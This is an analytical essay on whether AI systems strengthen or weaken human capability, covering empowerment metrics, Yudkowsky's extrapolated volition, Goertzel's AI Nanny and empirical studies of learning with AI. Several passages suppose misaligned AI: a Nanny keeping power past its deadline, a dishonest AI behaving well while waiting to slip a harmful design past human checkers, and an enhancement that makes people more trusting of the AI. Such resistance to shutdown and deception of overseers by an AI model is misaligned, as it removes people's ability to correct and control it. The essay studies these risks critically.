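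The designers could include understanding and achievement in the AI's definition of welfare, which would raise *V*. But the AI would still decide how much safety to give up for them. It would also have to consider the harm enhanced people might do to one another, since someone clever enough to understand its biology research might also be able to make a plague. An AI that kept everyone comfortable and dependent would then have a fairly strong, and perhaps sometimes correct, argument that it was protecting them.

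### Measuring how much people can do

Some researchers want AI to increase what people are able to do, without having to guess what they want or what would make them happy. They often use *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the maximum, over all the ways a person could choose her actions, of the mutual information between her actions *A* and the state *S* that results:

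*E* = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

*H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about the result before knowing her actions, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows them. The difference is how much her actions determine the result, in bits.

Suppose a woman is in a room with a locked door and no key. She can only stay where she is, so an observer has no uncertainty about where she will end up, and her empowerment is 0 bits. With a key, she could reach three other rooms or stay where she is. If she is equally likely to choose any of the four, the observer starts with log₂4 = 2 bits of uncertainty and has none after learning what she did, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a prankster carried her to a random room whatever she did, she could still end up in any of the four, but an observer who knew her actions would still have 2 bits of uncertainty. Her empowerment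 would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this measure, empowerment, to train assistants. In one simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person in the centre of a grid, and an assistant that didn't know where she wanted to go could move them. Some assistants guessed her goal from her movements. When they considered only two possible goals, they always succeeded if one was correct, but only 55 per cent of the time if neither was. Sometimes they put a block on the square she wanted and then waited for her to move again, though she had no useful move to make. The assistant that maximised her empowerment always freed her, but she took about five steps to reach her goal instead of between two and three.

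The team also had 20 people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. True empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of positions the spacecraft could reach from each state. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the reward. But if the researchers gave the reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, apparently because landing would have ended other possibilities.

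The study counted landings by player and copilot together, so it can't show whether anyone became a better pilot. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a programming assistant, which learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 per cent of the time, although it made fewer suggestions. Leaving the important decisions to the programmer is valuable, but it doesn't necessarily improve her judgement.

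### A key or a doorkeeper

If an AI always opens the door for the woman in the locked room, she can reach four rooms, so her empowerment is 2 bits, the same as if she had a key. Pettit would say that the AI's control of the door makes it her master, but that control doesn't change her empowerment. An AI that maximised her empowerment would therefore have no reason to give her a key unless it calculated what she could do without its help.

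The standard measure also doesn't account for what she knows. Suppose the door has a keypad with a four-digit code, and she has time for one attempt. *Some* sequence of actions opens the door, so her empowerment is already 2 bits, even if she doesn't know the code. Teaching her the code wouldn't increase it. A measure like this can't reward an AI for making people more intelligent, because much of intelligence is knowing which action to take.

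Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a better measure for this purpose. They define a person's power as

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

where *V*(*g*) is now the probability that she achieves goal *g* if she tries to, given what she knows and how well she reasons. They make ζ greater than 1 so that reliable results count for more than lucky ones. With ζ = 2 and an unknown code, she can certainly stay in her room, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching any other room she chooses. Her power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.0001²), which is almost exactly 0. If she learns the code, it rises to 2 bits.

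| Her situation | Empowerment, counting the AI's help | Empowerment without the AI | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, no key | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| AI opens the door whenever she asks | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Keypad, code unknown | 2 bits | 2 bits | About 0 bits |
| Keypad, code known | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Heitzig and Potham explicitly want to give the AI an incentive to improve human cognition. But they calculate what a person can achieve given how the AI will actually behave, so an AI that always opens the door for her again scores as well as one that teaches her the code. If the AI failed to open the door 1 per cent of the time, her power would be log₂(1 + 3 × 0.99²), or about 1.98 bits. Teaching her the code would add only about 0.02 bits, unless what she learned also helped her with other doors. This measure therefore gives an AI less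 reason to teach people as it gets better at serving them.

Calculating people's power as if the AI were absent would solve the problem, but the AI would then get no credit for anything that stops when it leaves, such as flying planes. Designers could reward both the power people have with the AI and the power they would have without it, but they would have to decide how much convenience to give up for independence.

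Their formula for combining different people's power is more encouraging. In one version, the AI tries to make the sum of 1/2^*W* over all people as small as possible. Two people with 2 bits each give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Giving each of them one more bit reduces the sum to 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. If the AI enhanced only one of them, the other would still contribute 1/4, so the sum would stay above 1/4. One extra bit for each is therefore worth more than any gain for just one of them. An AI with this goal would have a strong reason not to create the elite that Vinge feared.

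An AI might also empower people in ways they don't want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a couple who have far fewer choices of holiday after having a child. We wouldn't want an assistant to talk them out of having one. A mathematician who spends ten years on one theorem also gives up many other possible lives. An AI that always kept people's options open might prevent them from doing anything important. The paper also warns that someone could easily reverse the sign in its formula and build an assistant that minimises human power.

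*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026) sets out a related objective, which measures each person's power by their ability to attain a range of possible goals, then combines these measures across people and over time. The AI would steer towards states where people have more long-term power, so it could have a reason to increase what people can do as well as to protect it. But the AI's designers have to supply a model of how humans behave when they pursue each goal, and this model would probably be least accurate for enhanced humans, because nobody has observed any.

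### What a wiser humanity would ask for

An AI could instead try to work out people's *extrapolated volition*, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to apply this reasoning to all of humanity and act where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed.

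Only the AI's model of Fred has to become wiser, so humanity could get the decisions that better-informed people would make without anyone becoming better informed. The AI would raise people's intelligence only if their extrapolated selves wanted it to. Many of them probably would, since few people wish they understood less, but this is a guess. Yudkowsky disliked such guesses so much that he asked members of a mailing list to donate $10 for every 48 hours they spent arguing about what the AI would decide.

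When a reader, Samantha Atkins, asked why humanity shouldn't just improve itself, he said the best plan he could think of was to have the AI give people "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that it would provide emergency aid and leave the rest of humanity's work to humans. Once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their extrapolated wishes, they could govern by direct vote. His advice about the pace of change was to "take it sloooow".

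He also suggested limiting how far the AI should trust a greatly changed version of a person. The harder it would be to explain a future self's wishes to the present self, the less the AI should act on them, though it should still listen if the future self wanted to prevent something. For example, an enhanced Fred could veto an operation that present-day Fred would regret, but the AI shouldn't push Fred into an operation just because a self he couldn't understand approved of it. Yudkowsky soon decided that rules like this might belong in a good society rather than in the AI's initial goal, and he declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it.

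The two main problems listed in LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* are that the proposal would be extremely hard to carry out and that human values may not converge. If extrapolated people disagreed about enhancement, the AI would have to leave the question open. A strong majority could be worse, because Yudkowsky admits that a selfish 80 per cent might exclude the other 20 per cent from power or make sure that they grew up selfish too. He would not use a bill of rights to prevent this, because it would impose the programmers' own morality on everyone. As a safeguard, he considered having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI before it took over.

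The plan for ending the AI's guardianship is also weak. The AI would judge whether people were ready to govern by comparing their decisions with its own model of what they would want if they were wiser. If the model were wrong, people who rightly disagreed with it would look immature. They would have trouble proving otherwise, because Yudkowsky thought the AI should let people develop their own philosophies, without arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. This would be good for their growth but would make it very hard for them to correct the AI.

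### How to help people without weakening them

Five years later, in *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky considered how a friendly superintelligence could help people while leaving them in charge of their own lives. He thought help can weaken people in two ways. They may stop trying because they expect someone to rescue them, or the helper may control the outcome so tightly that their efforts make no difference.

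His example is an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. Her work made no difference to how much she ended up with, even though she appears to have done nearly everything herself, because if she had been going to earn nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she earns $999,750 on top. This AI has given her 4,000 times as much money, yet it has interfered less, because every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer.

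The same distinction applies to uplift. Suppose an AI brought everyone's knowledge of economics up to the level needed to follow the national budget. Someone who had studied for years would end up level with someone who had never studied, and neither would have much reason to study further. If the AI instead gave everyone a better memory and let them choose what to learn, their efforts would still matter. They might still learn at very different rates, so the AI would have to accept some inequality to preserve their freedom.

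Yudkowsky would prefer to change people's surroundings before changing the people themselves. He suggests that the AI could give them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to learn and use. Gravity, for example, applies without exception, so people can learn how it works and build planes that fly. In an earlier post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that would set up such rules, fade into the background and eventually vanish when people no longer needed it.

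But one commenter objected that rules people would actually like might be too complicated to work without an intelligence behind them. Gravity acts on every object in the same way, but a rule that nobody can die in an accident would need something to decide what counts as an accident and to intervene in time. People would then be living with a hidden ruler they might be unable to predict. Simple rules would avoid this but would protect people from fewer harms.

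### A nanny that is supposed to leave

Ben Goertzel has proposed a more limited guardian, which he calls an AI Nanny. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to prevent disasters. It would also work to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Meanwhile, researchers would work out how to create a much greater superintelligence safely. Goertzel dislikes the idea but compares it to government, which he also finds odious and necessary.

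Goertzel's AI Nanny must hand over control to "a more intelligent AI" within 200 years. Raising human intelligence isn't among the goals he lists for it. One of those goals might prevent it, because the Nanny must block any technology that threatens its ability to do its job, and enhanced humans could easily seem to be such a threat. He hopes that some copies of himself will eventually merge with powerful AI minds, but only after the 200 years are over. In his 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a version that would hold back greater superintelligence forever.

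A fixed date is easy to check, and the Nanny can't argue that people aren't ready. But the date may be badly wrong. If researchers solved the problem in 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they haven't solved it after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for stepping down. The plan sets no limit on how many times people could relaunch it.

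The Nanny might also find reasons to stay in power. Goertzel argues that it would have no motive to become a dictator, because greed and ambition come from human psychology and its makers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals. He may be right about greed, but an AI can want to keep power without being greedy, because leaving could interfere with its other goals. Suppose the deadline arrives and the Nanny thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its successor will let millions of people die. Its instruction to prevent deaths then conflicts with its instruction to leave. Its designers would have to ensure that the instruction to leave took priority, even when the Nanny believed that leaving was a mistake.

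Building a superintelligent AI that would choose to raise human intelligence would require solving much of what makes alignment difficult. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny AI would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. *First human upload as AI Nanny* accepts that Goertzel's version of the Nanny AI would be hard to control and proposes a guardian that differs less from humans, such as an uploaded person. But an uploaded person might also be reluctant to give up power, as human rulers often have been.

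Guardians have sometimes given up power when others were monitoring them. After the Second World War, the United Nations placed 11 territories under the supervision of countries that had to prepare them for self-government or independence. A UN council examined reports, received petitions and sent inspectors. All 11 territories became independent or joined other states, the last being Palau in 1994. The governing countries also faced pressure from independence movements and other governments. No outside power would be strong enough to make an AI Nanny give up control, unless its designers had left humans some way to shut it down.

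The Nanny's powers could expire every ten years unless people voted to renew them. The Nanny would then have to persuade people to keep it, rather than people having to prove that they could manage without it. But after it had run the hospitals and power stations for several generations, voters might renew its powers every time because no human knew how to do the work. For the vote to be a real choice, the Nanny would have to start training people to replace it long before anyone wanted to dismiss it.

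## Whether today's AI systems build skill or dependence

Researchers can give people an AI for an hour or a few months, then take it away and test what they can still do, but they can't observe several generations of voters living under an AI Nanny. The results of these experiments seem contradictory at first. In one trial, students learned about twice as much from an AI as in a good class, but in others, people with an AI learned less than people without one.

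### Pupils who lost their chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. They attended a large school in Turkey, where about fifty classes took four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised without AI, another could ask GPT-4 anything through an interface like ChatGPT's, and a third used a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

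During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and those with the tutor earned grades 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The tutor largely prevented this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised alone.

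Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning. People who wrongly believe they understand something have little reason to ask for more teaching.

Teachers had also given the tutoring chatbot correct solutions and advice about common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot, which gave answers more readily, got only about half of the problems right. Wrong explanations may have caused some of the harm. A current model would make far fewer errors in school maths, but students would also be more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is nearly always right.

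In a newer trial, university students learning to write proofs also did better on homework with AI but not on the next exam. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compares 75 students who got early access to an AI support system with 78 who got it later. The early group scored about 2.6 points higher on homework, after adjustment for previous marks. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the exam gave no clear evidence that early access had helped or harmed students' learning.

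### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Adults who supervise AI at work need to be able to spot its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire that ability when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write correct solutions to both.

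Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had to find errors, read code and explain concepts, but not write any code, so the quiz tested checking and following but not command. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, gives the average scores as 50 per cent for those who had used AI and 67 per cent for those who had not. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.

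The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used it:

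| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
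| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, and the other twelve about 33. The programmers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. Even with that possible advantage, the higher-scoring twelve did hardly any better than the whole group that had no AI. This suggests that careful use avoided the harm, but gives little reason to think people learned more with the assistant than they would have by struggling alone.

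Shen and Tamkin also gave people a reason to hurry by asking them to finish as fast as they could and paying everyone the same $150. Engineers who expect to use a library for years might try harder to understand it.

### AI tutors that improved learning

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class at Harvard in autumn 2023. They published the study in 2025, and Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the preliminary results. In the study, 194 physics students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. Half had the first lesson in class, where they worked in groups with an instructor, and the second at home with the AI. The other half had the first lesson at home with the AI and the second in class.

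Students averaged 4.4 on the test after an AI lesson and 3.6 after a class. They gained about twice as much from the AI, which implies an average of around 2.8 before the lessons. But students using the AI could work at their own pace at home, and the instructors had written it detailed instructions for each lesson. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students remembered a month later.

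*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or Google's LearnLM model, and a human approved or rewrote each of the model's messages. Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 56.2 per cent of the time after a hint, 60.7 per cent after a human tutor and 66.2 per cent after the supervised AI. The difference between the AI and the human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in the humans' favour to 12.4 points in the AI's.

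The supervisors sent about three-quarters of the AI's messages with little or no change. Their most common reason for stepping in was to adjust the pace, often because the AI kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. Three of the five supervisors interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from the AI.

These tutors relied on a lot of human preparation or supervision, but the AI tutors in *StudentBench* (2026) had much less. They decided what to teach, planned the lessons, held the conversations and wrote the practice problems for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Students learned roughly as much from them as from human tutors.

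A trial in Taipei tested whether an AI teaches better when it also decides what a student should practise next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang et al., 2026) reports on 770 pupils who took a five-month programming course at ten high schools. All of them had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort, and they had to solve each problem before moving on. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem for the rest.

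The algorithm estimated each pupil's starting level, her likely ceiling and how fast she was learning. Its evidence included how many serious attempts she made and what she said to the chatbot, since a pupil who asks what a variable stands for is probably learning more than one who demands the solution. Pupils given the adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group on a written exam without AI, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better than not having one.

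### Answers, effort and the reason to learn

Whether the AI gives answers or makes the user work explains much of this pattern. The tutors that improved learning mostly asked questions, gave hints and set problems, while the Turkish pupils and the low-scoring programmers could get the AI to do the exercise for them. But withholding answers did not raise exam scores in Turkey, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn.

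In one experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9 per cent, probably only six or seven people, had it write for them, and their essays a week later were no better than those of students who had not been allowed it.

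These students used the same model as Shen and Tamkin's programmers and had the same time limit, but the AI had the opposite effect on their learning. One possible reason is that Contractor and Reyes told students to expect tests and paid them partly by results, whereas the programmers received a flat fee and were told to be quick. The subject matter also differed. A student can learn what carbon capture is by reading a clear explanation, but people learn to find errors in code largely by finding them. An AI may therefore harm learning most when it takes over the activity that builds the skill.

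Outside experiments, many college students apparently use AI to get answers, according to Anthropic findings cited by FutureEd, an American education think tank. It is hard to tell from ordinary coursework how much this harms their learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that students score much higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams where they can't, but warns that assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

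### Doctors after months of AI help

Experiments on learners can't show what happens to people who already have a skill and no longer fully exercise it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did many examinations without it.

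In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about six of every hundred patients the doctors were now missing adenomas they would have found before.

The study was observational, and two other figures suggest that something besides lost skill was involved. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since such systems usually increase detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Assigning doctors at random to months with and without AI, and then testing them all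 without it, would give a much clearer answer.

In a study that Contractor and Reyes review, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the AI's draft was better than their own. If this difference is common, AI could improve today's experts while making it harder to train their successors.

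### A million and a half conversations with Claude

People also hand over decisions about their own lives to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. They call this disempowerment, which is quite different from having little empowerment as measured in bits.

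Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those on software.

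In some conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude to write their messages to a romantic partner and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later wrote that they regretted sending them because "it wasn't me". In others, Claude agreed with people who believed they were the victims of elaborate conspiracies. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because most people don't return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

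The study provides limited evidence about skill because Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars would not count as disempowered. By the same standard, a citizen who depended completely on an AI for sound, honest political advice might not count as disempowered, although she could never tell whether the advice was sound.

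The findings also call for caution because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and relied on Claude models for the classifications, though these were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether this change reflected newer models, more vulnerable users, a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot or some other cause.

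The paper's most worrying result for uplift is that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general. Ratings fell well below average only when people showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Those who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average.

### What developers say they want

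The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. It accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. It also says Claude should help people become "smarter and saner", which comes close to a goal of raising human intelligence. OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, says the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them" and forbids it to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

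Both companies also want their models to respect people's choices, and many people choose to depend on the AI. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a pupil demands the solution to a maths problem and the model keeps guiding him towards it, because the developer of that product has told it to act as a tutor. Ordinary ChatGPT would normally give him the solution. Anthropic's test is also hard to apply, because people can sensibly endorse their reliance only if they know what they are losing, and the Turkish pupils did not.

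Commercial pressure mostly favours chatbots that give answers rather than make users work them out. Customers pay to avoid work, and a company whose chatbot replied to every request with a question would lose many of them to its rivals. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025 that guides students step by step, but students can switch it off when they get impatient. The pressure is weaker when the buyer isn't the user. A school, for example, has good reason to buy a tutor that makes pupils work. The industry also knows about the evidence of harm. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) cites studies in which general-purpose chatbots without teaching safeguards harmed critical thinking.

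Written rules are only evidence of what a company intends, and the few measurements of how models behave are mixed. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a second AI that scores replies according to what people tend to prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each up to 32 times, and used a preference model to pick the best answer. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so this part of training did little to make Claude's replies more or less disempowering.

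OpenAI had a clearer failure in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The same year, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published HumanAgencyBench, which tests, among other things, whether a model encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. They found low to moderate support for human agency across the models they tested. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. All these models are now old, and an outsider can't easily tell whether their successors are better.

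### Dependence that nobody intends

The flattering update and the Turkish pupils' lower marks came about without any AI wanting people to be weaker. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole society could lose control in a similar way:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, votes and attention.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human labour, competition pushes each of them to replace people with it.
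3. They then need people less, so they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. Humanity could therefore lose its influence for good even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since a ruler who doesn't need taxes from his citizens can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues also think that losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, voters might want a law to protect human jobs, but AI-run companies would lobby against it and AI-written media would shape voters' opinions of it.

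Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud contributed to both the paper and the Claude study, which adds an earlier stage to the paper's account. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If those teams win by letting the AI make most of the judgements, work may stop reflecting human values even though humans still appear to be doing it.

One reply is that dependence is normal. People in cities can't grow their own food, yet few worry about being ruled by farmers. But farmers also depend on their customers and compete for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this mutual need would disappear.

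A better reply is that people would have AI on their side too. An AI that served its user's interests could warn her that she was losing influence, explain how, and help her organise with others to stop it. This weakens the claim that the loss would go unnoticed, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure to replace people. A manager whose AI warns him against replacing his staff may still do so if his rivals are replacing theirs. Voters would also have to act on the warnings while politicians still needed their votes.

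### How far the evidence extends to superintelligence

More capable models don't seem to have produced more learning so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. It attributes this to teaching tasks that rarely needed anything the older model couldn't do. The harder part may be getting students to make an effort. A superintelligence might still teach far better than any current chatbot, because it could presumably be very good at motivating students too, and the gap between those two models is tiny compared with the gap between either one and a superintelligence.

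The trials also concern knowledge that humans already had, so a teacher could write the exam, mark it and notice if the AI had taught something false. The experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's chess ideas came closest to testing teaching beyond human knowledge, but even there a strong program could be used to check which move was right. None of the trials lasted longer than a few months, so they can't show what happens to a profession after thirty years, when everyone who learned the work without AI has retired.

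We also cannot tell from chatbots whether a superintelligence would want people to learn. Chatbots do show that people can become dependent on an AI that gives them exactly what they ask for, so good intentions towards users are not enough. The ratings in the Claude study suggest that a superintelligence trained to win people's approval might learn to agree with them when it should correct them.

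In the trials where people learned more, they also had to take a test without AI. Schools, employers and examiners set such tests because people still need to do some things unaided. As AI improves, that reason will weaken, and students may reasonably ask why they should spend years learning something a machine does better.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble. Governments could similarly require some doctors, engineers and officials to work without AI for part of each month. This would preserve their existing skills but reduce output somewhat. It wouldn't help anyone understand what a superintelligence had discovered, because people would first have to learn that from the machine.

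## Trusting an enhancement that an AI designs

People can argue with a teacher, look things up elsewhere or stop listening. But if a superintelligence redesigned their brains, it would be altering the abilities they use to question it. They would want the enhancement so that they could judge what the AI told them, but its design for their brains might be the kind of work they couldn't judge.

### Judging the design before the uplift

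The problem is circular:

1. People without uplift can't reliably judge a superintelligence's most advanced work.
2. Human researchers probably can't produce enough uplift to change this for decades, so the superintelligence would have to design it.
3. That design would be part of its most advanced work.
4. So people would have to accept the design before they were able to judge it.

Patients often accept operations they don't understand, but a botched knee operation doesn't affect the patient's judgement, so the patient can still complain. A faulty enhancement might damage the judgement people would need to notice the fault. Suppose an enhancement made people better at physics and also slightly readier to believe the AI. They would pass every physics test, and if asked whether the AI was trustworthy, they would sincerely say yes. People whom an honest AI had enhanced well would give the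 same answer, so asking wouldn't reveal the fault.

Doctors could run some tests without understanding the design. They could try the enhancement on animals, then on a few volunteers, and compare the volunteers with people who had a sham operation. They could also give the volunteers problems that nobody had solved before, as long as a computer could verify the answers. These tests would show whether the enhancement worked and whether it caused seizures. They would be much worse at finding a change that affected people only in rare situations, such as a vote on whether to switch the AI off.

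No automatic test could fill this gap for every design. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people. The proof uses a program that carries out some other calculation and then does something harmful. The program does harm only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every calculation, whether it will finish.

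The proof doesn't rule out checking a particular design. A program that adds two numbers is plainly harmless, and engineers already prove that some programs of restricted kinds are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the hardest problems, but an enhancement can be much simpler than the AI that designs it. For example, people could limit the AI to gene variants already common among healthy people, so doctors could see how carriers of each one had turned out. Doctors still wouldn't know how thousands of variants would act together, and the rule would exclude most designs that only a superintelligence could think of.

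### Twenty small steps

Another way around the problem is to raise people's intelligence in stages, so that nobody has to approve a design far beyond their own understanding. The AI designs a slight enhancement, simple enough for today's best scientists to examine. Some volunteers receive it, and the scientists watch them for a couple of years. The volunteers, now a little more capable, then examine the design for the next step.

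However, small risks add up. If each step leaves people's values intact with probability 0.98, and the steps are independent, the probability that twenty steps do so is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

That leaves a one in three chance that something goes wrong. To raise the overall chance of success to 95 per cent, each step would need a success probability of about 0.997. Nobody knows how to measure such probabilities, so these figures only illustrate how reliable each step would have to be.

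The steps may not be independent. An AI is probably dishonest at every step or at none, so if dishonesty is the main worry, twenty steps may be little riskier than one. A dishonest AI could also behave well for ten steps while waiting for a design that its checkers were likely to misunderstand. If the main worry is honest mistakes about a brain that nobody fully understands, each step brings its own risk, and the calculation is more realistic.

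Checking each step would improve the odds. If the checkers found and reversed four out of five harmful steps, each step would do lasting harm only 0.4 per cent of the time, and all twenty would succeed with a probability of about 92 per cent. But the people who check the sixth step would have been shaped by the first five. If each step made people 2 per cent less willing to make sacrifices for strangers, no group would seem much colder than the one before it, but after twenty steps about a third of that willingness would be gone.

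Scientists could guard against this by comparing every group with people who had never been enhanced, and those people could keep the right to stop the programme. They wouldn't understand the later designs, but they could tell whether enhanced people kept their promises and looked after their parents. These checks would also slow the programme. If each group needed two years of observation, twenty steps would take forty years.

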